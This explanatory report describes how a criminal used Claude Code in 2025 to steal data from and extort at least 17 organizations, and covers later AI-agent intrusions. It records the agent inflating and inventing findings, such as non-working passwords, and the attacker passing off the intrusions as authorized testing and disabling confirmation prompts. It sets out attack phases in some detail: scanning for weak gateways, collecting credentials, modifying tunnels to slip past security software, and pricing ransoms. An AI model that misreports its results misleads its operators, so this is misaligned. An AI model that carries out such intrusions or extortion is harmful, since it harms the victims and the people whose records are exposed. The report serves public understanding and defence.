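# The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code, and how Anthropic stopped it

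## What Anthropic announced in August 2025

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organizations and extort them. Claude Code is a coding agent that can run commands on a computer as well as write text. By Anthropic's count, the criminal had targeted at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal took personal records from victims' networks, threatened to publish them, and demanded payments that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

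The announcement summarized Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes this case and nine others and labels whoever ran the campaign GTG-2002. The stolen material included Social Security numbers, bank account details, patient information and documents covered by US arms-export rules. Most of the ransom demands were for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and began developing a classifier, an automated screening model trained to recognize this kind of activity. It also shared technical details of the attack with the authorities and partner companies.

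### Cut off after the theft

Some early coverage gave the impression that nobody had been harmed. Cawley (2025), in *Anthropic Stops Hacker From Using Claude AI to Breach Companies*, wrote on the technology site Tech.co that Anthropic had prevented the hack "before it came to fruition". Sriram (2025), in *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, reported for Reuters that the company's internal systems "had stopped the attacks", and did not mention the 17 organizations. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) has "attempt" in its headline, although the article describes the hacker extorting at least 17 companies.

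The criminal already had the records when Anthropic stepped in. Anthropic describes ransom notes that appeared on victims' machines, and the criminal needed something to threaten victims with before writing them. On 28 August, the Japan Times correctly described the campaign as a data theft and extortion operation that had affected at least 17 organizations and compromised health and financial records.

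Part of the trouble may be Anthropic's word "disrupted", which security companies use for any step that interferes with an operation, even one taken after the damage is done. Here, Anthropic's ban ended the criminal's access to Claude but could not undo the earlier data theft or ransom demands.

Cawley wrote of "up to 17 companies", but Anthropic gave 17 as a minimum, and the targets included government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the criminal "targeted" the 17, and in the full report that the operation was "potentially affecting" them. Neither phrase means that all 17 lost data. The full report identifies at least four that did, a defense contractor, a financial institution and more than one healthcare provider, but Anthropic gave no total for the organizations that lost data.

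### Chatbots, agents and Claude Code

Claude is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to requests. An intruder who uses it as a chatbot gets advice at most, and still has to type the commands, read the results and work out what to try next.

An agent takes over those chores. Claude Code works in the terminal, the window where a user types commands to the computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the model uses the output to choose the next command. This continues until the model judges the job finished or the user steps in. For example, if a programmer asks it to fix software that keeps failing a test, Claude Code opens the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again.

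That loop also works for tasks other than programming. It can run a network scanner as easily as a software test, and the criminal used it to scan networks. Anthropic said in its announcement that AI models were now performing attacks, "not just advising" the people who carry them out.

Anthropic could intervene because the model runs on remote servers, even though the commands run on the user's machine. Every turn of the loop sends the model a new request through the user's account, so Anthropic has a record of what passes through the account. Closing the account stops the loop, but the criminal keeps everything that the earlier turns produced.

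### Data extortion and ransomware

Anthropic said explicitly that this campaign worked differently from ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be used without a key the attacker offers to sell. An organization with good backups can recover from ransomware without buying the key, by wiping its machines and restoring the files.

In data extortion the attacker copies the files and demands money not to publish them. Backups are no help here, because the victim still has its files, and the trouble is that somebody else has them too. A victim who pays gets a promise that the attacker will delete the copies, with no reliable means of checking. The threat weighs most on organizations that hold other people's secrets, which fits the list of sectors in this case fairly well. Many criminal groups combine the two methods. (The August report does contain a ransomware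 case, but it concerns a different criminal, who built the software with Claude's help and sold it to others.)

### Where "vibe hacking" comes from

Anthropic put the case under the heading "vibe hacking", a term it credits to unnamed "security researchers". The term evidently comes from "vibe coding", which the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in a post on X in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, defines vibe coding as building an application by telling a language model what you want, trying the result and asking for changes, without looking at the code. BGR's *Anthropic Says Bad Actors Have Now Turned To 'Vibe Hacking'* introduced the newer term by referring to the older one.

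By analogy, a vibe hacker gives an AI agent a general goal in an intrusion and leaves the technical steps to it. The analogy is loose, because Karpathy's vibe coder forgets that the code exists, whereas this criminal gave Claude Code a written file of preferred methods. A few months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) stated that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the vibe hacking case. The term fairly describes handing over the technical work, but it understates how much the criminal still decided.

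### The reports before and after

The August report was the second in a series, and a change in Anthropic's rules came shortly before it.

- 23 April 2025: Anthropic published its first threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), with "March 2025" in its title. It contains four case studies. In one, an operator ran more than 100 social media bot accounts for paying clients and reached tens of thousands of real users. In the other three (leaked passwords for security cameras, a recruitment scam, malware by a novice) Anthropic had not confirmed that the schemes worked on anyone.
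- 15 August 2025: In Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the company announced a new section of its rules on hacking, to take effect on 15 September.
- 27 August 2025: Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign.
- November 2025: Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, which it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group aimed at roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful.
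- June 2026: Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five of the users behind them had misused Claude Code.
- September 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that also steals data and threatens to leak it.

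The extortion campaign was a clear escalation from the cases Anthropic described in April. Those mostly involved people using Claude to prepare tools and texts, with no confirmed victims of a break-in. In August, Anthropic reported that organizations had had records stolen and that Claude had issued commands inside their networks.

The policy change of 15 August may have been partly a response to the campaign. Anthropic later dated its vibe hacking findings to June 2025, so it probably knew of the case when it rewrote the rules. In public, it gave more general reasons. It said that its own agentic tools had advanced quickly over the previous year and that they brought risks of "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks", and it cited the spring report as evidence.

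Anthropic had not permitted hacking before then, and it had already banned the accounts in all of its spring cases, including the camera and malware cases. The new section specified which kinds of malicious break-in to computers, networks and infrastructure the policy forbids, and a separate help article gave examples for agents. Security work, such as searching a system for weak points, was still allowed with the owner's consent. The distinction has to depend on consent because hired testers and intruders type many of the same commands, and the extortionist had told Claude Code that the work was authorized testing. A rule like this gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing an account, but someone has to notice the account first.

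The extortion campaign is separate from the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In those incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during Anthropic's own tests, with no criminal involved. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth such case, which dated from January 2026 (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

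### Who the attacker was

Anthropic has said very little publicly about the person it banned. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said that the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, a digest of Klein's interview with The Verge, refers to a "cybercrime ring". That is probably loose wording, since Klein said in the same interview that one person with an AI agent can now do what used to take a team. Even so, it isn't certain that one person was responsible, because Anthropic sees accounts and the requests made through them, and more than one person can use an account.

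The full report includes a request that Claude Code communicate in Russian, but this does not establish that the attacker was Russian. The request appears in a reconstruction of the attacker's instruction file, which Anthropic labels as simulated. Even a genuine request would only show which language the attacker wanted to work in. People in many countries speak Russian, and a careful criminal might pick a language to mislead.

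The attacker's skill is just as hard to judge. Anthropic calls the attacker "sophisticated", but argues in the same report that a complex attack no longer implies an expert attacker, because the AI can supply the expertise. If that is right, the quality of the intrusions is weak evidence of what the attacker could have done alone.

The label GTG-2002 does not reveal who was behind the campaign. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal designation for people it observes abusing AI. In its September 2026 report, the company published online aliases for some attackers. But it published no alias or country for GTG-2002 and did not mention an arrest. As Sriram noted, it also did not publish technical traces such as internet addresses, although it had shared some privately.

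Anthropic declined to name the 17 victim organizations, and Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many had paid, or how much.

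## How the extortion campaign worked, from search to ransom note

Anthropic divides the campaign into five phases: finding targets, getting into networks and collecting passwords, preparing malicious software, taking and sorting data, and making the demand. The attacker went through the sequence separately for each of the 17 organizations, and probably worked on the software during break-ins, whenever a tool failed.

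Public accounts disagree about how long the campaign lasted. Anthropic counted at least 17 organizations in "just the last month", or about one every two days. The Hacker News, a security news site, dates the activity to July 2025, while Gizmodo says it lasted more than three months. Both durations could be right if the attacker started in the spring and Anthropic counted only the latest month's victims, but then the total is probably higher than 17.

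### The standing instructions

The attacker used Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools installed, and gave Claude Code standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md. Claude Code looks for a file with this name and reads it at the start of every session. This is an ordinary feature, and Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* recommends it for anything a programmer would otherwise have to explain again, such as coding conventions or a project's layout.

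A long operation needs something like this because, as Anthropic's engineers wrote, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*). Running one very long session doesn't solve the problem either. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and the output from scanning a large network can use up much of it. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall details less accurately as the window fills. When it is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out details that turn out to matter later.

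The file restored the attacker's preferences in full each time, so the attacker did not have to explain the same tools, methods and priorities again for each victim.

Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, with bracketed descriptions in place of most of the text. Besides the request for Russian and the claim that the work was authorized testing, it covers the attacker's tools, ways of collecting passwords, and a seven-step checklist for each new network, from the first survey to securing a way back in. It also includes instructions to keep logs. These matter because the file could record what the attacker wanted, but not which networks Claude had already entered or which passwords worked there. An agent that logs those details can read them later and resume a half-finished break-in.

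Anthropic called the instruction file "simply a preferential guide", and the documentation says Claude treats such files as context but is not guaranteed to follow them. Claude itself still worked out how to get into a particular network and which data to take.

### Finding targets

The attacker seems to have supplied a scheme for ranking targets, along with tools that catalogue devices connected to the internet. Claude wrote search scripts and scanned thousands of VPN endpoints. A VPN, or virtual private network, lets employees reach their organization's internal network from outside, and the endpoint is the gateway through which they log in. The gateway has to be reachable from the internet, so a stranger may be able to get through it if its software has a known flaw.

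Anthropic reports "high success rates" in identifying vulnerable systems but gives no figure. The scripts sorted thousands of potential entry points around the world by country and type of technology. Sorting by technology was probably more useful for the break-ins. A flaw usually affects one maker's product, so a method that works on one gateway will often work on others of the same type.

Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic. The attacker looked for weak equipment first and found out afterwards whose it was, which would explain why the victims have so little in common. The attacker did choose among targets later, though. In a simulated summary of one operation, the attacker asks Claude to connect to several access points and identify the organizations behind them. The summary then lists a number of commercial targets as abandoned and names a government financial institution as the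 main focus. If the real sessions went like this, the search turned up more ways in than the attacker could use, and the attacker chose among them based on which organizations they led to.

### Getting in and collecting passwords

To break in, Claude needed an entry point and some knowledge of the equipment there, and the search had produced both. The attacker may sometimes have also had login details, since another simulated summary refers to access details the attacker supplied.

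Once inside, Claude scanned the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including database servers and domain controllers, the servers that check the passwords of everyone in an organization. Claude also extracted several sets of credentials (usernames with passwords, or data that serves the same purpose). An employee's password gives access only to what that employee is allowed to use, so the attacker needed accounts with more access. Claude advised the attacker on how to get them and how to move between machines.

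Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether Claude or the attacker was entering commands at any given moment. Anthropic sometimes describes Claude as scanning and extracting, and sometimes as assisting or advising. Perhaps it did both, depending on the session.

This phase gave the attacker working passwords and showed where an organization kept its records. A simulated report on one government institution lists the most powerful credentials on the network, the complete database of logins, and access to financial platforms and to the systems that protect the institution's data. It also lists destroying the backups and encrypting the entire infrastructure as things this access makes possible. So the attacker could apparently have carried out a conventional ransomware attack on a victim like this, but chose to steal data and threaten to publish it instead. Anthropic doesn't give a reason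 for the choice.

### Preparing malicious software

Even with passwords, the attacker sometimes needed a tunnel to work inside a network from outside it. A tunnel is a program that carries traffic between the attacker's computer and machines that can't normally be reached from the internet. Tunneling programs are widely available, but security software detects and blocks the common ones.

Claude produced altered versions of an existing tunneling tool, then wrote a new program that did the same job without any of the old tool's code. When a version failed to get past the victim's security software, Claude suggested further changes. Programmers use Claude Code in much the same way when a test keeps failing.

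Anthropic has not said how often the finished programs worked. The attacker needed a connection for the next phase that would stay open long enough to extract large amounts of data.

### Taking and sorting the data

Using the passwords and the connection, Claude copied data from the victims' systems. It then pulled out thousands of individual records with names, addresses, financial information and medical details, and organized them by how the attacker could make money from them.

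Criminals have long been able to steal files in bulk, but until recently the work of reading them seriously limited this kind of crime. An intruder who copies a company's servers gets a huge number of spreadsheets, contracts and emails about a business he knows nothing about. Someone has to find the few documents the company would pay to keep private, and repeat that search for each of the 17 victims.

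Three months before Anthropic's announcement, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted that language models would remove this constraint. (Carlini works at Anthropic.) They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. An attacker can raise the profit per victim by studying each one closely, but that takes human labor, which grows with the number of victims. Criminals therefore had to choose between a few well-studied targets and a great many generic ones, and most ransomware groups chose the second. They often threatened to leak many gigabytes of possibly sensitive files without knowing much about what was in them.

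The researchers tested the idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and nearly a third of the items it flagged were not passwords. A language model found over 600, and fewer than one in twenty of the items it flagged were wrong. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the conventional tool did very badly, while the model did about as well as in English. The model's ability to work across languages would be useful in a campaign with victims in several countries.

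Finding passwords is still a kind of pattern matching. In a harder test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, all the emails of one employee at a time and asked it to describe the people he corresponded with. From remarks about groceries in some messages and secret meetings in others, it correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague, without needing any single email to state it. A blackmailer would want this kind of inference, which a keyword search can't make.

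Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks too expensive to run widely. Processing all the Enron mail at the level of the second test would have cost several thousand dollars, a lot to spend on the inboxes of 150 ordinary people. But they were mainly thinking of personal computers. An organization can pay far more than an individual, and a few thousand dollars for reading the files looks modest beside a demand of $75,000 or more. In that respect, the extortion campaign was an easier case than the one they analyzed. They also pointed out that a criminal can tolerate a model's mistakes, since an attack that fails one time in ten still brings in nine tenths of the money.

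### Setting the price and wording the threat

Claude analyzed the financial records in each victim's sorted data to decide how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that quoted exact financial figures and the number of employees.

Anthropic hasn't published any of the actual ransom calculations, but its simulated exhibits suggest that they took into account how much the victim could afford and how much a leak would cost it in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Claude could work out what the victim could afford from its budgets, cash holdings and investments. An extortionist presumably wants a figure comfortably below both amounts, so that paying seems possible and cheaper than a leak.

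The attacker demanded a ransom from each victim, in most cases $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, within 48 to 72 hours. Penalties rose in steps after the deadline, and each victim was given its own email address for replies. The attacker built the ransom notes into the start-up process of the victims' machines. Two or three days is very little time for an organization to find out what the attacker copied, take legal advice and obtain that much cryptocurrency.

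Claude also tailored the threats to the regulations in each victim's industry. Hospitals have legal duties over patient records and banks over customer accounts, so the same theft exposes them to different regulators and penalties. Exploiting these differences requires knowing the rules as well as the stolen files, but Claude had presumably learned a good deal about the rules in training, so the attacker didn't need to know them.

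Data extortion used to work in nearly the opposite way. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which a group called CL0P stole data from more than 100 organizations through a single software product. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that close to a quarter of them paid. It says the tactic worked in those years partly because victims were not confident that they could tell what had been taken, and regulators were still working out how to enforce the rules on reporting breaches. The notes in the 2025 campaign gave victims much more detail about what had been stolen. Itemizing the data may have been a way to pressure victims who had become harder to frighten, although no public evidence shows that it brought in more money than a vague threat would have.

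The legal threats also had a weakness. Paying might have kept the records off the internet, but in many places an organization must report a breach of personal data whether or not it pays. A good lawyer would have told a victim this well before the 48-hour deadline.

### One simulated victim: a defense contractor

Anthropic's report includes a simulated ransom note to a defense contractor. Anthropic's team wrote the note after analyzing files from the real operation. At least one defense contractor did lose data in the campaign, but the details in the note are illustrative.

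An attack on a company like this would begin with a vulnerable gateway in the list of thousands. The attacker wouldn't need to be looking for a defense contractor. Claude would get in, collect passwords and find that they open the accounting system, the engineering files and the email archive. The attacker would copy all of it through the tunnel, and Claude would read it.

The note picks up from there. It is addressed to the company's executives by name and sets out the stolen material in four groups:

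- **Financial systems:** login details for the company's banking, transaction records, and the ability to make wire transfers.
- **Government contracts:** contract numbers and prices, specifications for weapons systems, and documents under export control.
- **Personnel records:** employees' tax numbers, pay, home addresses and retirement accounts.
- **Intellectual property:** hundreds of gigabytes of technical data, years of email, the findings of regulatory inspections, and quality-control records with failure rates.

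Each group supports a different threat. The banking details make fraud possible. Employees could sue over the personnel records, and the failure rates would interest the company's customers. The attacker emphasizes the contract documents most, because US law restricts who may see technical data about weapons, and a contractor that loses control of such data risks penalties and the loss of its contracts. In the note, the attacker threatens to send material to export-control agencies, defense oversight bodies and tax authorities, as well as to competitors, foreign manufacturers and the press.

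The attacker then demands a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency, presenting it as a fraction of what the company stands to lose. The attacker offers sample files as proof. If the company pays, the attacker promises to destroy the data, verify its destruction, and provide an assessment of the company's security. If the company refuses, the attacker threatens to release material on a timetable and commit financial fraud.

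Much of this could go into a note to any manufacturer, because almost every company fears lawsuits and lost customers, and a criminal could write it without AI. The contract numbers, inspection findings and failure rates could only come from reading the files, and these details would convince an executive that the threat was real.

### If the victim refuses to pay

In case victims refused to pay, Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls a "profit plan" for each one, which set out several ways to make money from the same data. The simulated example is for an organization with donors and an endowment, evidently a charity or something similar. The plan first lists what the attacker has (budget figures, investments, salaries by department, and a database of donors with their contact details and giving history), then gives four options.

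The plan gave the attacker four options. The first was to extort the organization directly by threatening to reveal salaries, sell the donor data or alert regulators. The second was to sell the data to other criminals instead, with separate prices for the donor list and the financial documents. The third was to threaten major donors individually with disclosure of what they had given. The fourth combined the others, so the attacker would extort the organization first, sell the data if that failed, and make demands of individual donors at the same time. The plan recommended working in stages, beginning with the organization.

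With a plan like this, the attacker loses less money when a victim refuses to pay, because they can still sell the data. The plan also spreads the harm to people who had no part in the negotiation. If a charity refuses on principle to pay, the criminal may then contact its donors directly.

Some of the numbers in the simulated plan are doubtful. The plan has fields for the probability that direct extortion will succeed and for "guaranteed" revenue from selling the data. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had records of past negotiations or sales to base these figures on, so they were more likely educated guesses, even the revenue called "guaranteed." The attacker may still have found them useful, at least for deciding what to try first.

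### Who was exposed

The harm depends as much on the kind of data stolen as on the kind of organization. A bank account can be replaced, but a Social Security number is very hard to change and a medical history is impossible to change, so patients of the healthcare providers may be at risk of fraud or embarrassment for years. The attacker also took government credentials, and until the agency resets them, the attacker or a buyer may be able to use them to get into its systems.

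The harm in the defense contractor's case goes beyond the company and its staff, because arms-export rules exist to keep technical knowledge away from foreign militaries.

Anthropic identifies the emergency services and religious institutions only by sector and does not say which records, if any, the attacker obtained from them. A religious institution's member or donor lists would be sensitive because they can reveal what a person believes. Anthropic reported no interruption to emergency services, and theft without encryption normally leaves a victim's systems running.

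### Whether anyone paid

Public reports do not show whether any victims paid, or how much. In the wider market, 19 percent of victims paid when thieves had stolen data without encrypting anything, according to Coveware figures for the third quarter of 2025, which includes July and August, in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. SecurityWeek reported from the same analysis that the median ransom payment, across all types of attack, was $140,000 and the average about $377,000. The demands in this campaign were about the same size as those payments, which suggests that whoever set them, Claude or the attacker, had a realistic idea of what victims were paying.

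As an illustration only, at a rate of 19 percent, about three of 17 victims would pay. Coveware's figures come from cases it handled, and organizations that hire a specialist firm may behave differently from those that don't. It is also unclear how many of the 17 received a demand.

Victims have since become even less willing to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the payment rate for theft without encryption at 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. One reason it gives is that victims are more wary of what may happen after they pay. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a different criminal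 group then turned out to be holding samples of it.

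## How much of the hacking the AI did, in 2025 and since

Asking how much of the hacking Claude did in the extortion campaign could mean asking what share of the steps it carried out, who made the decisions, or what the attacker could have done without it. The answers can differ a lot. An agent may run every command while a person chooses every target and sets every ransom. An expert may also hand nearly all the steps to an agent just to save time, even though he could have done them himself.

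Anthropic's two descriptions of the campaign look contradictory until one separates these questions. In August 2025 Jacob Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case, directing operations. Klein was talking about the steps, and Claude did have a part in every phase from the search for targets to the ransom note. The November wording is about decisions. (By then Anthropic also had a reason to stress the human role, because it was presenting a newer case as the first of its kind.)

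"End-to-end" still goes a little further than the published evidence. It fits the range of Claude's work but could imply that Claude did everything, and Anthropic's own account suggests that the attacker sometimes supplied access details and that Claude sometimes only gave advice. However, a simulated exhibit in Anthropic's August report describes the attacker as having disabled confirmations, presumably the prompts in which Claude Code asks permission before running a command. If so, the attacker directed Claude by setting goals and reading results, without approving each step.

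Anthropic gave no figure for the split between human and machine in the extortion campaign. It did give one for the espionage campaign.

### The espionage campaign

GTG-1002, the group behind this campaign, targeted about 30 organizations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, including some at major technology companies and government agencies. Most of the attempts either failed or left no sign of success that Anthropic could see.

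The extortionist seems to have used Claude Code largely unmodified, with a file of instructions. GTG-1002 built a program around it. The program divided an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network, testing a password or extracting data, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. It collected the results, tracked each attack's progress, and started the next phase. Claude could operate a web browser and security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Some of what Anthropic calls autonomy therefore came from ordinary software that people had written in advance.

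An attack started when an operator entered a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, often while other instances mapped other targets, and looked for a flaw. When it found one, it wrote code to exploit the flaw, checked that the code would work, and wrote up the results. A person then read the write-up and decided whether to go ahead.

After approval, Claude broke in, collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. A person reviewed the passwords and authorized access to the most sensitive systems. Claude then went through the databases, sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, and proposed what to take. A person approved that too. According to Guru and colleagues, the operator also directed the final download to the attackers' machine in at least one intrusion.

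Claude also kept written records from one session to the next. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 eventually passed its access to other teams, who stayed in the networks for longer operations.

People chose the targets and reviewed Claude's proposals at three later points in each break-in. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected a proposal, so it is unclear how much control this gave them. The reviews were close to a formality if the operators approved nearly everything, but if they often refused or redirected Claude, a good part of the campaign's success came from their judgement, even if the reviews took only a few minutes.

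### Four percent of the time, or 20 percent of the effort

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than anybody can type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Both observations are good evidence that Claude worked unattended for long stretches, but they aren't enough to calculate a percentage, and Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at one.

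The report gives times for Claude and the human operator in two worked examples. In the first, Claude spends one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and the operator spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operator's share of the total time is about 3 percent if both take their shortest times (2 minutes out of 62) and 4 percent if both take their longest (10 minutes out of 250). The share is highest, about 14 percent, if the operator takes 10 minutes and Claude takes one hour. The second example, the extraction of a database, gives similar results.

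| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Human share, short with short and long with long | Highest possible human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3 to 4 percent | 14 percent |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4 to 5 percent | 14 percent |

These shares are well below 10 to 20 percent because the examples begin when the operation is already running, and so leave out the time people spent choosing targets, building the program around Claude and setting up each attack. The operators also had to check Claude's results, and may have done some of that checking away from Claude, where Anthropic could not see it. Any estimate of human effort based on Claude's records alone is therefore probably too low.

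Time is also an odd measure of who did the work, because the AI's share of the hours doesn't show how long people would have taken to do it by hand. The human share of the campaign would be close to zero if measured by number of commands, but it might be more than half if measured by number of decisions that the operators cared about.

### Results the AI invented

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have achieved, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

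The seriousness of the obstacle depends on the kind of mistake. A false password barely slows an attacker, because a program can test it automatically. Only someone who knows the subject would notice that Claude has misjudged a document's value, and nobody can tell what Claude overlooked without searching again. In extortion, a victim who spots an invented figure in a ransom note also has reason to doubt the rest of it. Anthropic mentioned no such errors in the extortion campaign, though only the victims could have compared the notes with the facts.

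By 2026 some attackers routinely checked their AI agents' findings for easily detected mistakes. Anthropic describes a group that told its agents to supply evidence for any flaw they reported. A Russian-speaking criminal ran a second test on each of his agents' findings to see whether it gave access before adding it to a report.

Penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, deal with the same problem. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience in this work, nearly all of whom had used language models in their testing over the previous year. Three quarters of the users said they substantially verified a model's output before building on it. Sixty users worked mainly in the style of vibe hacking, and 46 of them still had to intervene.

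### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the main source on what attackers have delegated to AI since the 2025 campaign. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they are not a fair sample. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. The cases are better evidence of what ambitious attackers can get an agent to do than of what most attackers do with one.

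Anthropic's evidence on GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operator, fits public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

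Automated workflows set up servers, sent deceptive emails, watched for victims who fell for them, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to recognize the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they had. In the email operation, a person stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' instructions. Yet Anthropic also says that a human made each targeting decision. Of the 2026 cases, this one shows most clearly how much the AI's share of the steps can differ from its share of the decisions.

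The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) get much of their data through software companies that hold it for many customers. One affiliate broke into such a company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also obtained more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let software act as a logged-in user. The tokens came from over 40 corporate tenants, which are organizations' separate areas in a shared cloud service. AI agents did nearly all the work of obtaining them, which took about 34 hours.

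That is about one set of tokens a minute, but the affiliate did not have to break into 40 organizations one after another. The tokens came from a store of login sessions, and an intruder who reaches a store like that can copy many at once. The times for single intrusions are a better measure of speed. One operator went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and another breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

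GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who Anthropic believes probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations. It took student data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retailer's live systems.

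A lead agent divided the work of surveying and exploring networks among many others running in parallel. The group also had agents search security products and network equipment for unreported flaws, and the agents kept working while their operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some may not have been real, since Claude had often overstated its findings in 2025, but the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab.

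**CyberXero** is the security company SOCRadar's name for a Russian-speaking criminal, active since at least July 2026, who breaks into networks and sells the access. The evidence for this operation comes from SOCRadar rather than Anthropic. SOCRadar found a folder that the attacker had left exposed on the internet, with the stolen data, the agents' configurations and logs of the AI sessions. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) summarizes the findings.

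The attacker ran Claude Code with 51 specialized agents. A single automated run scanned 4,708 targets and got into the administration panels of 429 websites, about 9 percent of the targets. It then planted 32 backdoors in 61 seconds. CyberXero stole 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organizations.

At the same time, CyberXero was attacking Ukrainian energy companies and utilities by hand. The Changsha group divided its work similarly, using automated workflows against targets around the world while its members reserved their hands-on work for victims in China. A likely reason is that mistakes matter less in a mass campaign. If an agent blunders on one website out of thousands, the attacker loses only that website, but a blunder inside a power company could alert the defenders and end the operation.

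Anthropic cautions that in its own cases, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, especially which targets to attack, how to make money from the results, and whether the results were any good. It also cautions that more AI autonomy did not mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation makes each attack cheaper, but the damage depends largely on what the victim has to lose.

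In the 2025 campaign, the extortionist got help from Claude in moving from one machine to another inside victims' networks. This was uncommon among the attackers Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 of the banned accounts and found that only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude this way, while 69 percent had used it to develop tools, mostly malware.

The balance between human and AI work may be shifting. The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second. They attribute part of the change to attackers doing more work inside live networks, but say better detection may also have contributed.

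### Whether one person can do a team's work

Klein's broader claim was that one person with an agent can now do what used to take a team. Anthropic calls this gain "uplift" and defines it as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

Speed and scale are the best arguments for the claim. The extortion campaign reached at least 17 organizations, in about a month by Anthropic's count. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist running Claude on stolen API keys targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14, which is a lot of unfamiliar networks for one person to understand. Several of the other cases provide little evidence about lone attackers because teams carried them out. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced state group, and the group in Changsha had several operators.

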